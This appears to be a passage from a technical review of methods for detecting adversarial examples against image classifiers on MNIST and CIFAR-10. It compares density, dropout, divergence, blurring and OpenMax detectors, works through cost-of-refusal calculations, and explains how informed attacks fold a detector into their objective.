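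### Density in the last hidden layer

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), Feinman, Curtin and colleagues assumed that ordinary images fill only a thin, curved region of the space of all possible images. This region is called a manifold. Turning a 3 into a real 8 means redrawing strokes, which keeps the image on the manifold. An attack changes the classifier's answer without redrawing the strokes, so it should leave the image slightly off the manifold.

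They looked for this in the last hidden layer, where training has already pulled the ten digits apart into clusters. If the network labels an image $x$ as digit $t$, the detector compares the layer's output $\phi(x)$ with its outputs for the training images of that digit, $X_t$:

$$K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

$K(x)$ is a kernel density estimate. Each training image adds nearly 1 if it is close to $x$ and nearly 0 if it is far away. The bandwidth σ sets what counts as close. The detector rejects $x$ if $K(x)$ is below a threshold.

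Suppose there are only three training 8s and σ is 1. An ordinary 8 at distances of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 from them has a density of 0.64. An attacked 3 that the network labels as an 8, at distances of 2, 2 and 2.5, has a density of 0.013, about one-fiftieth as high.

Feinman and colleagues also followed a few MNIST digits through an iterated attack. The density for the original digit fell at each stage while the density for the wrong digit rose, and the two usually crossed near the point where the label changed. The method therefore relies on the attack stopping before the image moves well inside the wrong cluster.

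### Uncertainty from dropout

For images that end up close to the wrong cluster, Feinman and colleagues added a second measure based on dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step. Designers normally turn dropout off after training, but if it stays on, the network gives a slightly different answer each time it processes the same image. The answer should be stable for an ordinary digit, but an attacked digit's answer may depend on units that are sometimes switched off.

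The uncertainty is the variance of each digit's probability over repeated runs, summed over the ten digits. Suppose four runs give an attacked 3 probabilities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1 for the digit 8, with the rest going to 3. The probabilities for 8 and 3 each have a variance of 0.125, so the uncertainty is 0.25. An ordinary 8 with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00 has an uncertainty of 0.0001. Feinman and colleagues used 50 runs and averaged the variances instead of adding them, which changes only the scale.

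Gal and Smith (2018) found some support for the reasoning behind both measures. They worked with artificial digits derived from MNIST, for which they knew the true density. Attacked images lay off the manifold, and a nearly ideal measure of uncertainty tracked the density. Dropout approximates such a measure with less computation. According to *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018), more exact methods are hard to scale to large datasets.

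The first two columns of figures below give the share of attacked MNIST digits whose uncertainty was higher, or density lower, than that of the digit they came from. The last gives the AUC of a detector that combines both measures:

| Attack | Higher uncertainty | Lower density | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 95.6% | 0.906 |
| Iterated FGSM, stopping when the label changes | 99.2% | 98.0% | 0.972 |
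| Iterated FGSM, continuing well past that point | 60.7% | 90.5% | 0.821 |
| JSMA | 98.7% | 98.5% | 0.981 |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 98.5% | 98.4% | 0.979 |

Half of the images that the detector had to accept carried random noise as strong as the attack, which made the test harder than most in that respect. However, Feinman and colleagues had trained the combined detector on examples of the same attacks, which made them easier to detect.

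The third row shows that an attacker can weaken this detector without knowing it exists. If an attack continues after the label changes, it moves the image to a place where the network consistently gives the wrong answer, so dropout no longer reveals much.

Carlini and Wagner tested the dropout measure by itself. With a threshold of 0.02, it caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA digits at a false alarm rate below 1%. It caught 75% of the digits from their own L2 attack.

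### Too unusual for one digit, too typical of another

Miller and colleagues noticed that kernel density uses only half of the available evidence. An attacked 3 that the network labels as 8 should look unusual for an 8 and, because the alteration is small, still look too much like a 3. The detector uses whichever other digit has the highest density as its estimate of the original.

Let $f_8$ and $f_3$ be the densities of the image under the two digits. Their detector turns these into a pair of probabilities, and does the same with the network's softmax outputs $F_8$ and $F_3$:

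$$P_8 = \frac{f_8}{f_8+f_3}, \qquad Q_8 = \frac{F_8}{F_8+F_3}$$

with $P_3 = 1-P_8$ and $Q_3 = 1-Q_8$. The suspicion score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$D(P\,\Vert\,Q) = P_8 \ln\frac{P_8}{Q_8} + P_3 \ln\frac{P_3}{Q_3}$$

The score is zero when the hidden layer and the final answer agree. Here are four invented images that the network labels as 8:

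| Image | Density under 8 | Density under 3 | $P_8$ | $Q_8$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 8 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.01 |
| Untidy 8 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.01 |
| Ambiguous digit | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Attacked 3 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.36 |

The untidy 8 and the attacked 3 have the same density under 8, so a kernel density detector can't distinguish them. The divergence separates them easily. It also accepts the ambiguous digit, because the network's output is as uncertain as the densities. More confident errors get higher scores. If $Q_8$ for the attacked 3 were 0.999 instead of 0.90, the score would be 5.03.

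Because the statistic uses ratios, an image that is far from every digit can still get a low score if its two tiny densities happen to be in the right proportion. A scribble could therefore score as low as the untidy 8. This makes the statistic better suited to altered digits than to the unfamiliar images that OpenMax was designed to reject.

### Several layers and pairs of units

Miller and colleagues then made the detector more sensitive by replacing the kernel estimate with a Gaussian mixture, which describes each digit's cluster as a sum of a few bell-shaped distributions. They also computed the score at more than one layer and kept the highest, since an alteration may be easier to detect in an early layer than in the last.

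The detector also divides each score by how often the network normally makes that particular mistake. If the network normally misreads 1% of 3s as 8s but only 0.01% of 1s, an image labelled 8 is much more suspicious if it resembles a 1 than if it resembles a 3, so the resemblance to a 1 gets 100 times the weight. This makes attacks between similar digits harder to catch, as Bendale and Boult had predicted for OpenMax.

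The last step, modelling a layer's units in pairs, is the one that improved detection of JSMA. A few disturbed units hardly affect a density computed over hundreds of units at once, but a pair containing a disturbed unit looks very odd by itself. The detector scores every pair (79,800 in a layer of 400 units), gives more weight to units with strong connections to the next layer, and averages the results.

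### Results on MNIST

The tests used LeNet-5, a small convolutional network that classified 98.1% of ordinary test digits correctly. Miller and colleagues produced 9,762 successful FGSM images, 9,845 JSMA images and 9,894 Carlini-Wagner L2 images. They attacked only digits that the network had classified correctly, and 98.1% of 10,000 is 9,810, so either the accuracy or the last two counts must be slightly off. They report MNIST detection results for FGSM and JSMA but omit the Carlini-Wagner results, which would have been the most informative.

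For the noisy tests they added random noise, matched to the attack's mean and variance, to the ordinary digits. They then retrained the network on noisy digits and attacked it again. The figures are AUCs, and a dash means that they gave none:

| Detector | FGSM, clean | FGSM, noisy | JSMA, clean | JSMA, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density of Feinman and colleagues | 0.975 | 0.875 | – | – |
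| Divergence with the same kernel | 0.970 | 0.905 | – | 0.881 |
| Divergence with a Gaussian mixture | 0.992 | 0.870 | – | – |
| Highest divergence over two layers | – | 0.957 | 0.931 | 0.891 |
| The same, weighted by ordinary mistakes | 0.989 | 0.955 | 0.940 | 0.896 |
| Pairs of units | – | – | 0.989 | 0.933 |
| Counting white pixels | – | – | 0.947 | 0.906 |
| Counting white regions | – | – | 0.97 | – |

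The detector mentioned earlier, which catches 94% of FGSM digits at a 3% false-alarm rate, uses a Gaussian mixture. With noise, the best detector catches 91% at a 6% false-alarm rate. For JSMA on clean digits, the pairs version catches 91% at a 7% false-alarm rate.

The main figures come from three different detectors, but an operator has to install one of them, or combine them and accept more false alarms. The mixture model that did best on clean FGSM digits did worst on noisy ones.

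The table also shows that comparing two classes did not improve FGSM detection on clean digits. With the same kernel, the AUC went from 0.975 to 0.970. The comparison helped when the ordinary digits were noisy, since a noisy 8 is unusual for an 8 but doesn't look like a 3. It helped most when the network and the densities came from clean digits but some test digits were noisy. Kernel density then had an AUC of 0.783, and the divergence had 0.920.

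Larger alterations were easier to detect. The pairs version had an AUC above 0.98 when JSMA changed an average of at least 5% of the pixels. Ko and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*, found the same with a detector that uses the gradient of the winning digit's score with respect to the pixels. They trained one autoencoder per digit to reproduce the gradient patterns of ordinary images and flagged patterns that it reproduced badly. The AUC for FGSM was 0.958 at a strength of 0.1. They also list the detection accuracy of Feinman and colleagues' method as 0.78 at a strength of 0.1, rising to 0.89 at 0.3.

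### How much of this is due to MNIST

The bottom rows of the table are a reason for caution in generalising from digits. Counting white regions requires no knowledge of the network, yet against JSMA it beat every version of the divergence except the one with pairs, which beat it by only 0.02. With noise, even counting white pixels did better than the divergence over whole layers.

Faint attacks show up differently, as traces of grey in the normally black border. A detector by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel uses principal component analysis, which rewrites each image as a mixture of 784 fixed patterns, ordered by how much ordinary images vary along them. Attacked digits contain far more of the last patterns than ordinary digits do. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this and traced it to the border pixels. The last 74 patterns consist mainly of these pixels, so together they account for less than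 $10^{-30}$ of the variation in the training digits. The difference disappeared on colour photographs.

Digits are also regular enough for a network to fill in missing parts. In *Trust but Verify*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2019) hid a square covering 5% of the image. A small network for the predicted digit, trained only on images of that digit, then guessed the hidden pixels from the rest. A bad guess suggests that the label is wrong. Against FGSM, this method detected 96% of attacked images labelled 1 with a 2% false alarm rate, but only 76% of those labelled 2 with a 17% false alarm rate. People write 2s in more ways than 1s. A single false alarm rate for all ten digits can therefore hide a much higher rate for one of them.

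A more elaborate version by Yi and colleagues searches for the closest image that a generator of the predicted digit can produce. It detected 97% to 100% of attacks, with false alarm rates of 0% to 4.4%. They tested only 90 ordinary images per digit, though, so a digit with no false alarms could still have a true rate of about 3%.

Some detectors fail even on MNIST. Li and Li's detector, which applies principal component analysis to the hidden layers, had done well on photographs attacked with L-BFGS. When Carlini and Wagner tried its first stage on their own attack, it caught 62% of the attacked digits, with a false-alarm rate of 37%. A statistical test that compares whole batches of images couldn't tell 100 attacked digits from 100 ordinary ones. But two networks trained to recognise digits attacked with Carlini and Wagner's method caught about 98% of new ones.

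### The fall on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Researchers commonly use it as the next test after MNIST, and most of these detectors do worse on it. In tests by Miller and colleagues, the kernel density detector's AUC for FGSM fell from 0.975 on MNIST to 0.827 on CIFAR-10. Their best version reached 0.927. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, that version reached 0.911 and caught 81% of attacked photographs at a 12% false-alarm rate, or 96% at a 28% rate. The networks trained to recognise Carlini-Wagner images caught 70% at a 40% false-alarm rate.

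Part of the reason is that Miller and colleagues' network misclassified more of the unaltered photographs (10.5%) than of the unaltered digits (1.9%). Their detector can mistake a dog misclassified as a cat for an attack, because the image is unusual for a cat and too typical of a dog. At an overall false alarm rate of 8.5%, the detector flagged 15.9% of the misclassified photographs. When they left such photographs out of the test, the AUC of one version rose from 0.876 to 0.916. This is only about a third of the gap to a perfect score, so there must be other causes.

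Attacks on photographs also change the image less. In Feinman and colleagues' tests, the iterated attack that stops when the label changes had an average L2 distortion of 2.62 on MNIST and 0.48 on CIFAR-10. The AUC of their combined detector was lower on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, falling from 0.97 to 0.81 for this attack and from 0.91 to 0.72 for FGSM.

Feinman and colleagues found that 92% of photographs altered by a Carlini-Wagner attack had a lower density than the originals. Carlini and Wagner found that 80% had a higher density, which makes the detector useless. These results seem to contradict each other, but the tests used different attacks and networks. Feinman and colleagues used the L0 attack, with an average L2 distortion of 2.70, on a network that was 82.6% accurate. Carlini and Wagner used the L2 attack on a better network, which they could fool with an average distortion of about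 0.17. The second test is more relevant because an attacker would choose the smaller alteration.

Carlini and Wagner thought that the kernel density detector did well on MNIST because it amounts to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by the training images most like it. Earlier work had found that a closely related classifier resisted attacks on MNIST effectively. On this view, the detector works because digits cluster neatly, and there is no reason to expect photographs of dogs and lorries to do the same.

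The fall doesn't occur for every attack, however. Dropout detected 95% of photographs altered by the Carlini-Wagner attack, compared with 75% of digits. The iterated attack that continues past the boundary was also easier to detect on CIFAR-10, with an AUC of 0.95 compared with 0.82 on digits. Dropout didn't help detect that attack, since the network became more uncertain about only 4% of the attacked photographs, but 99% of them had a lower density.

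Recent detectors have narrowed the gap between attacks. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) reports detecting more than 97% of attacked CIFAR-10 photographs at a 1% false-alarm rate, for every attack tested. FGSM can still be harder to detect than other attacks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.982 for PGD and 0.880 for FGSM.

It is unclear how much the earlier layers contribute. In Miller and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, an earlier layer gave the highest score 77% of the time. But *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), which used AlexNet and 16 attacks, found that five of six detectors did better with the last hidden layer alone than with all the hidden layers joined together. A detector that scores the layers separately and learns from examples of each attack how to combine them did best. Joining the layers into one long list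 may make the useful units harder to pick out, a problem Miller and colleagues tried to solve by using pairs.

### Detectors of 2025 and 2026 on MNIST

Researchers now treat MNIST mainly as a preliminary test, but some recent papers still report it with clear false alarm rates. The broadest comparison is by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*. Their own detector picks one unit from each layer to form a path, learns what values ordinary digits produce along it, and combines the verdicts of 21 paths. The table gives the percentage of attacked digits that each detector caught at 5% false alarms:

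| Attack | Mahalanobis distance | Critical paths, chosen using FGSM only | Critical paths, chosen using all five attacks | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 83.9 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 98.7 |
| PGD | 20.8 | 65.1 | 76.2 | 99.7 |
| JSMA | 90.0 | 89.9 | 94.1 | 99.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 66.3 | 57.5 | 82.8 | 100.0 |
| DeepFool | 66.6 | 60.6 | 85.4 | 100.0 |

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's logits are from the average for the predicted digit, allowing for how much they normally vary. It is similar to OpenMax, and it missed four out of five PGD digits. PGD normally runs for a fixed number of steps, so it can move an image well into the wrong class, which is also why dropout failed in the earlier test.

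The two middle columns show how much it helps to know the attacks in advance. Zhao and colleagues chose the paths by how well each one caught sample attacks. When the samples were all FGSM, the detector was nearly perfect on FGSM but missed over 40% of Carlini-Wagner digits.

Feature squeezing, the method of Xu and colleagues, uses the network's outputs rather than its internal activity. It compares the outputs before and after simplifying the image and flags large differences. It was almost perfect on digits, but in the same comparison it detected at most 15% of the images from any attack on CIFAR-10 photographs, and none from the Carlini-Wagner attack. Random guessing would have detected 5%, so the settings probably didn't suit photographs. Even so, a result on MNIST may predict little about performance on other images.

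*What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025) reports results for five detectors against FGSM at a strength of 0.25. Its own detector, ConceptLens, caught every attacked digit with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. An older detector, NIC, also caught every one, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. Zhao and colleagues found that NIC caught only half of FGSM digits at a 5% rate. Both results may be right, because the thresholds differ and the attack strengths may too. FGSM at 0.25 alters digits so heavily that catching every one is not a demanding test.

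Zhang and colleagues took a different approach, which shows clearly why a system must reject more ordinary digits to catch larger attacks. They measure the margin, the gap between the winning logit and the runner-up. Suppose the margin can't change by more than 5 for each unit of L2 distortion. An attacker limited to a distortion of 0.1 can change the lead by at most 0.5, and some of that change must erase the correct digit's lead, so the wrong digit can't lead by more than 0.5. A system that rejects every image with a lead below 0.5 will catch every such attack. If the attacker may use a distortion of 2, the system has to reject every image with a lead below 10, including many ordinary digits.

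For an ordinary network, nobody knows the exact limit on how fast the margin can change, so the detectors estimate it around each image. On LeNet-5, they caught every successful attack tested. For 92% to 98% of the attacks, depending on the distortion allowed, the simpler detector's estimate was high enough for a mathematical guarantee. The simpler detector's false alarm rate was 0.5% for distortions up to 0.1, 8% up to 0.5, 17% up to 1 and 47% up to 2. On CIFAR-10, its false alarm rate was 30% for distortions up to 0.1.

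The low rejection rates apply to attacks too small to matter much. On Carlini and Wagner's digit network, attacks needed an average L2 distortion of 1.36 to produce the easiest wrong label. If LeNet-5 is similar, a detector of this kind that covers a typical attack would reject between a sixth and a half of ordinary digits.

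## Rejection and blurring tested side by side

OpenMax rejects images and a blur filter relabels them, so their usual scores measure different things. They can be compared if the system labels an image, blurs it, labels it again, and rejects it when the two labels differ. Blurring then has a detection rate and a false alarm rate, as OpenMax does.

### Rejecting an image when blurring changes its label

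An attacker might alter a 3 so that the classifier labels it an 8. If the classifier labels the blurred image a 3, the change of label reveals the attack. If it labels the blurred image a 5, blurring hasn't corrected the error, but the label has still changed, so the system rejects the image. The filter misses a successful attack only when the blurred image gets the same wrong label, so it detects at least as many successful attacks as it corrects.

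Liang and colleagues used this rule with their adaptive noise reduction. In tests on digits and ImageNet photographs combined, it detected 95.00% of 21,673 successful attacks, and 97.81% of the images it flagged had been attacked.

False alarms occur because ordinary images can change label too. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review from the same group as Miller and colleagues' detector, points out that this happens when the classifier misreads only one of an image's two versions. Gu and Rigazio's error rates for correction give bounds on how often it happens with digits. Their convolutional network misread 0.9% of ordinary digits before blurring and 4.0% after blurring with the 11-pixel window, so the label must have changed for between 3.1% and 4.9% of them. Among attacked digits, it changed for at least the 56.2% that the blur corrected. With the 5-pixel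 window, the false alarm rate would be between 0.3% and 2.1% and the detection rate at least 46.2%. The detection rates could be much higher than these minimums, depending on how many of the remaining attacked digits moved from one wrong label to another.

Comparing probabilities instead of labels makes the test more sensitive. Xu and colleagues add up the changes in the ten softmax probabilities between an image $x$ and its filtered version $\tilde x$:

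$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=0}^{9} \left| F(x)_i - F(\tilde x)_i \right|$$

The score runs from 0 to 2. Suppose an attacked 3 has a probability of 0.99 for 8 and 0.01 for 3, and filtering changes these to 0.60 and 0.40. The label is still 8, but the score is 0.78. Filtering hardly changes the probabilities for ordinary digits. For a 2 by 2 median filter, a threshold of only 0.0029 was enough to meet Xu and colleagues' target of at most 5% false alarms. A fall in the winning digit's probability from 0.999 to 0.997 would produce a score above that threshold.

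With that filter, the network read 48.1% of attacked digits correctly, including the 13% that had not fooled it before filtering. The same filter detected 86.8% of the successful attacks. A 3 by 3 median filter corrected more digits (55.3%) but detected fewer attacks (78.1%). It also changed ordinary digits more, which raised the threshold to 0.0390. The filter that corrects the most digits may therefore not be the one that detects the most attacks.

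### A three-way comparison on photographs

Miller and colleagues compared blurring and OpenMax with the version of their own detector that models pairs of units. They blurred images using Li and Li's averaging method and ran OpenMax using its inventors' code. The images were CIFAR-10 photographs, which they attacked in much the same way as the digits.

OpenMax has two settings that Miller and colleagues chose using labelled examples of the attack, an advantage that their own detector didn't have. The table gives the order in which the three finished:

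| Attack | Their own detector | Blurring | OpenMax | Attacked images used to tune OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Best | Close second | Worst | 137 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | Best | Clearly behind | Clearly behind | 152 |
| JSMA | Best | Worst | Second | 250 |

Blurring did well on FGSM, but Miller and colleagues found that it lowered the classifier's accuracy on the ordinary photographs that the detector accepted. A detector can raise this accuracy if its false alarms fall mostly on photographs that the classifier would have got wrong. Their own detector flags misclassified photographs more often than others, which at one setting would raise accuracy on the rest from 89.5% to about 90.3%.

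They plot the loss from blurring but don't explain it. They also plot a full ROC curve for blurring, although comparing two labels gives only one pair of rates, and they don't say what they varied to produce the curve. They may have varied the amount of blur and returned the blurred photograph's label, which would explain both the curve and the loss.

Speed doesn't separate the methods much. Blurring took 0.63 milliseconds per photograph and their own detector 1.14, while computing one Carlini-Wagner attack took 720.

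Each comparison used a single attack strength, but the results depend on it. When Miller and colleagues weakened the Carlini-Wagner attack, their detector's AUC fell to 0.71, but only 31% of the attempts fooled the classifier. Stronger attacks fooled it more often but were easier to detect. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* reports that when attackers didn't know about the detector, at most about 13% of attempts both fooled the classifier and escaped detection.

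### Whether the order would hold for digits

The preprint of the article that Miller and colleagues published in *Neural Computation* in 2019 doesn't include the three-way comparison for MNIST. Its MNIST results cover only their own detector, the kernel density method and the simple counts of white pixels and regions. The 2019 review doesn't include the comparison for MNIST either. It repeats the FGSM and Carlini-Wagner comparisons on CIFAR-10 and adds one on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. Miller and colleagues' detector did best on CIFAR-100 too, with an AUC above 0.9, although OpenMax had 150 labelled attack images to learn from.

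Blurring should raise fewer false alarms on digits than on photographs. Xu and colleagues' 2 by 2 median filter lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs from 94.84% to 89.29%, so it must have changed the label of at least 5.5% of them. On MNIST it lowered accuracy by only 0.15 points and changed at most 1.3% of the labels. But Miller and colleagues' detector also does better on digits, so on MNIST blurring might outperform it or trail it by more than it does on photographs.

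The choice of filter could also change which attacks blurring works best against. With a 2 by 2 median instead of an average, Xu and colleagues caught at least 84% of JSMA attacks on CIFAR-10 and at least 98% of Carlini-Wagner L2 attacks, but only 19% of FGSM attacks. Miller and colleagues found almost the reverse for blurring. The two groups also used different forms of FGSM. Xu and colleagues took one step of fixed size, while Miller and colleagues almost certainly took many small steps and stopped soon after the label changed. Blurring can easily undo an attack that stops so early. Miller and colleagues' results therefore don't show that blurring in general is good against FGSM and poor against JSMA.

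Miller and colleagues were also testing their own method, and they set up the two methods they compared it with. Who sets up a method can greatly affect its results, even when everyone acts in good faith. Xu and colleagues' best combination of filters caught 84.5% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 in their own tests. The same method caught at most 15% when Zhao and colleagues used it as a baseline. Miller and colleagues did tune OpenMax on attacked images, so poor setup is a less likely explanation for its last place on FGSM. They gave blurring no comparable help, and a different filter might have changed its result on JSMA.

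### OpenMax against a cascade of detectors

Li and Li had earlier compared OpenMax with their own detector on ImageNet photographs attacked with L-BFGS. Their detector works through the convolutional layers of AlexNet in order. At each layer, a small classifier uses simple statistics of the output, such as the extremes and quartiles, to test whether the photograph looks ordinary. If it does, the system accepts the photograph at once. Otherwise the photograph goes to the next layer's classifier, and the system rejects only photographs that fail at every layer. This arrangement, called a cascade, suits the task because most ordinary photographs are easy to recognise at the early layers.

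A single layer was between 57.5% and 79% accurate, and the full cascade was 83.4% accurate, with an AUC of 0.907. Li and Li report that the cascade beat OpenMax by over 9% in AUC and 11% in accuracy. If these are percentage points, OpenMax had an AUC below 0.82 and an accuracy of about 72%. The test set contained 5,000 ordinary photographs and 2,000 attacked ones, so labelling every photograph as ordinary would have been 71.4% accurate.

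OpenMax's low score is somewhat surprising, because L-BFGS changed the logits in a way that OpenMax should detect. Li and Li found that ordinary photographs had, on average, about one category with a logit above 20, while attacked photographs had 0.01. The attack had lowered the logits generally, which softmax outputs don't show. Logits that low should lie far from the class averages that OpenMax stores. Poorly chosen settings may partly explain the low score.

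The cascade also had an advantage because Li and Li trained it on 2,000 photographs attacked with L-BFGS, the attack they used in the test, whereas OpenMax learns its class averages from correctly classified images. Without any training on fooling images, the cascade still separated them from ordinary photographs with an AUC of 0.982. But OpenMax is also good at rejecting fooling images, and Li and Li didn't compare the two on that task.

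Li and Li's rule for refusing is like the cost rule described earlier, but it also includes the chance of an attack. Let $q$ be the probability that an image is an attack, $e$ the chance of misreading an ordinary image, $e_q$ the expected cost of labelling an attacked one, and $r$ the cost of refusing, with the cost of an ordinary error set at 1. The system should refuse when

$$(1-q)\,e + q\,e_q \ge r$$

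If the classifier misreads 0.9% of ordinary digits and every attacked digit, and a refusal is penalized 0.3 times as much as a misreading, the system should refuse any digit with more than a 29% chance of having been attacked. Li and Li tested this rule on 2,000 ordinary photographs and 2,000 attacked with DeepFool. With a low penalty for refusing, the system refused every attacked photograph but also many ordinary ones. Raising the penalty led it to classify more ordinary photographs but also let some attacks through.

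### What refusal and recovery cost on digits

None of these studies tested OpenMax and blurring on the same attacked digits. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) does measure both rejection and recovery on MNIST, for a network with an extra "outlier" class trained on attacked digits. As the alterations grew, the network rejected more attacked digits and gave fewer their original label. It wrongly rejected about 0.5% of ordinary digits.

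A rough cost calculation can combine the separate results for blurring and detection. Suppose a wrong label costs 1 and a refusal costs $r$. Gu and Rigazio's convolutional network, with the 11-pixel blur, still misread 43.8% of attacked digits, so the average cost of an attacked digit is 0.438. Miller and colleagues' detector catches 94% of FGSM digits at a 3% false alarm rate. It recovers none of them and lets 6% through with a wrong label, so an attacked digit costs $0.06 + 0.94r$ on average. Refusing is cheaper when

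$$r < \frac{0.438 - 0.06}{0.94} \approx 0.40$$

In the earlier clerk example, $r$ is 0.02, and refusing is by far the better choice. If a refusal means turning away a customer who needs an immediate answer, $r$ could easily exceed 0.40.

Ordinary digits change the result considerably. Assume that the classifier without any defence misreads 0.9% of them, as Gu and Rigazio's did, and that the detector's false alarms fall equally on digits it would have read correctly and incorrectly. An ordinary digit then costs $0.0087 + 0.03r$ with the detector, 0.012 with the 5-pixel blur and 0.040 with the 11-pixel blur. The table gives the expected cost per 1,000 digits, in units of one wrong label:

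| Share of digits attacked | No defence | Blur, 5 pixels | Blur, 11 pixels | Refuse, $r$ = 0.02 | Refuse, $r$ = 0.3 | Refuse, $r$ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 12.5 | 40.4 | 9.4 | 18.1 | 27.3 |
| 1% | 18.9 | 17.3 | 44.0 | 10.0 | 21.0 | 32.7 |
| 10% | 108.1 | 64.6 | 79.8 | 16.3 | 50.2 | 86.5 |
| 50% | 504.5 | 275.0 | 239.0 | 44.1 | 179.9 | 325.4 |

When the refusal cost $r$ is very low, refusing has the lowest total cost in every row, though it saves little when attacks are rare. At $r = 0.3$, the 5-pixel blur has the lowest total cost if 1% of the digits are attacks. Refusing has a lower cost on the attacked digits, but false alarms account for 8.9 of the detector's total cost of 21.0. If 10% of the digits are attacks, refusing has the lower total cost. At $r = 0.6$, refusing never has the lowest total cost. If one digit in 1,000 is an attack, leaving the classifier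 undefended is better than either blur, and better than refusing unless $r$ is below about 0.04.

These calculations are only illustrative, because the blurring figures come from L-BFGS attacks on one network and the detection figures from an iterated form of FGSM on another. If L-BFGS attacks are harder to detect, or FGSM attacks are easier to correct, the table makes rejection look better than it is.

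Xu and colleagues' results allow a better-matched calculation, since they used the same filters on the same network and the same set of attacked digits for both purposes. The table below covers their Carlini-Wagner attacks aimed at the next digit up, all of which fooled the unfiltered network. The last column applies the same formula as before to attacked digits only:

| Attack | Filter | Corrected | Detected | Refusing is cheaper if $r$ is below |
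|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | Median 2 by 2 | 70% | 100% | 0.30 |
| L-infinity | Black and white | 100% | 100% | Never cheaper |
| L2 | Median 2 by 2 | 51% | 94.4% | 0.46 |
| L2 | Black and white | 83% | 100% | 0.17 |
| L0 | Median 2 by 2 | 39% | 82.2% | 0.53 |
| L0 | Black and white | 0% | 55.6% | 1.00 |

The median filter gives limits close to the 0.40 from the rougher calculation. Conversion to black and white gives limits from zero to one, depending on the attack. Conversion corrects every L-infinity digit, so there is no reason to refuse them. It corrects no L0 digits but changes the network's output enough to reveal more than half of them as attacked, so refusing is better whenever a refusal does less harm than an error. The percentages come from only 100 digits per attack, and about 50 for detection, so differences of a few points mean little.

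Correction also does much less harm to ordinary digits here. The median filter adds 0.15 wrong labels per 100, while the detector's threshold allows up to five false alarms per 100. If a refusal counts as 0.1 of a wrong label and the false alarm rate is 5%, refusing L2 attacks is worthwhile only when they make up more than about 1% of the digits.

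## What happens when the attacker knows the defence

Most of the detection and recovery rates so far were measured against attacks that ignored the defence. FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack search for a small alteration that produces a wrong label. Neither search requires the hidden layers to look normal or the wrong label to survive a blur, so a defence can beat these attacks by checking a property they don't control. An attacker who knows about the check can add it to the search, as LOTS did with OpenMax's class averages. Supporters of the third position count a defence as successful only if it still works against such an attacker.

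Carlini and Wagner made this case with ten detection schemes from seven papers. Against an informed attacker, five of the schemes made the classifier no harder to fool, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple datasets such as MNIST. The table covers five of the schemes on digits:

| Defence | Uninformed attacks defeated | Average L2 distortion of informed attacks |
|---|---|---|
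| None | – | 2.05 |
| 3 by 3 mean blur | 80% | No increase |
| Eleventh class for attacked digits | 98.5% | 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | 98% | 2.31 |
| Dropout uncertainty | 75% | 3.68 |
| Kernel density | Detected, no rate given | 3.81 |

A scheme's performance against uninformed attacks (middle column) is almost no help in predicting its performance against informed ones (last column). The two schemes that detected nearly every uninformed attack increased the distortion an informed attacker needed by only about a tenth.

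Kernel density did best on digits. A distortion of 3.81 is equivalent to changing every pixel by about 0.14, which Carlini and Wagner thought people would begin to notice. This helps if a person looks at the images, but it helps less in an automatic system, because the altered digit still fools the classifier and passes the detector.

### Adding the detector to the attack

The ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack can be used against the eleventh-class scheme without a new formula, because it treats "attacked" as one more class whose logit the wrong digit's logit must exceed. The attack succeeded on every image.

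A separate detector network takes slightly more work. Suppose its output $D(x)$ is positive for images it flags and negative for the rest. Carlini and Wagner kept the classifier's ten logits $Z(x)_i$ and added an eleventh:

$$G(x)_{11} = (D(x)+1)\cdot \max_i Z(x)_i$$

If the highest digit logit is 9 and $D(x)$ is 0.5, the eleventh logit is 13.5 and the output is "attacked". If the attacker lowers $D(x)$ to −0.2, the eleventh logit drops to 7.2 and the output is the wrong digit. The usual attack on these eleven logits therefore fools the classifier and the detector together. Because the eleventh logit is a multiple of the highest digit logit, it stays on the same scale as the others, so a single value of the constant $c$ can still balance distortion against success.

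For kernel density, they added a penalty to the attack's objective instead:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2 + c\cdot\big(f(x') + \max(-\ln K(x') - \tau,\; 0)\big)$$

$f$ is the original attack's measure of how far the target digit is from being the predicted class, and $K$ is the image's density under that digit. The threshold τ is the median of $-\ln K$ over the training images. In the earlier three-image example, the attacked 3 had a density of 0.013, so $-\ln K$ is 4.3. If τ were 0.5, the penalty would start at 3.8 and reach zero once the density rose to 0.61, when the image would be as typical of an 8 as the median training 8. The attack first finds an ordinary adversarial example and then adjusts it until the penalty is zero.

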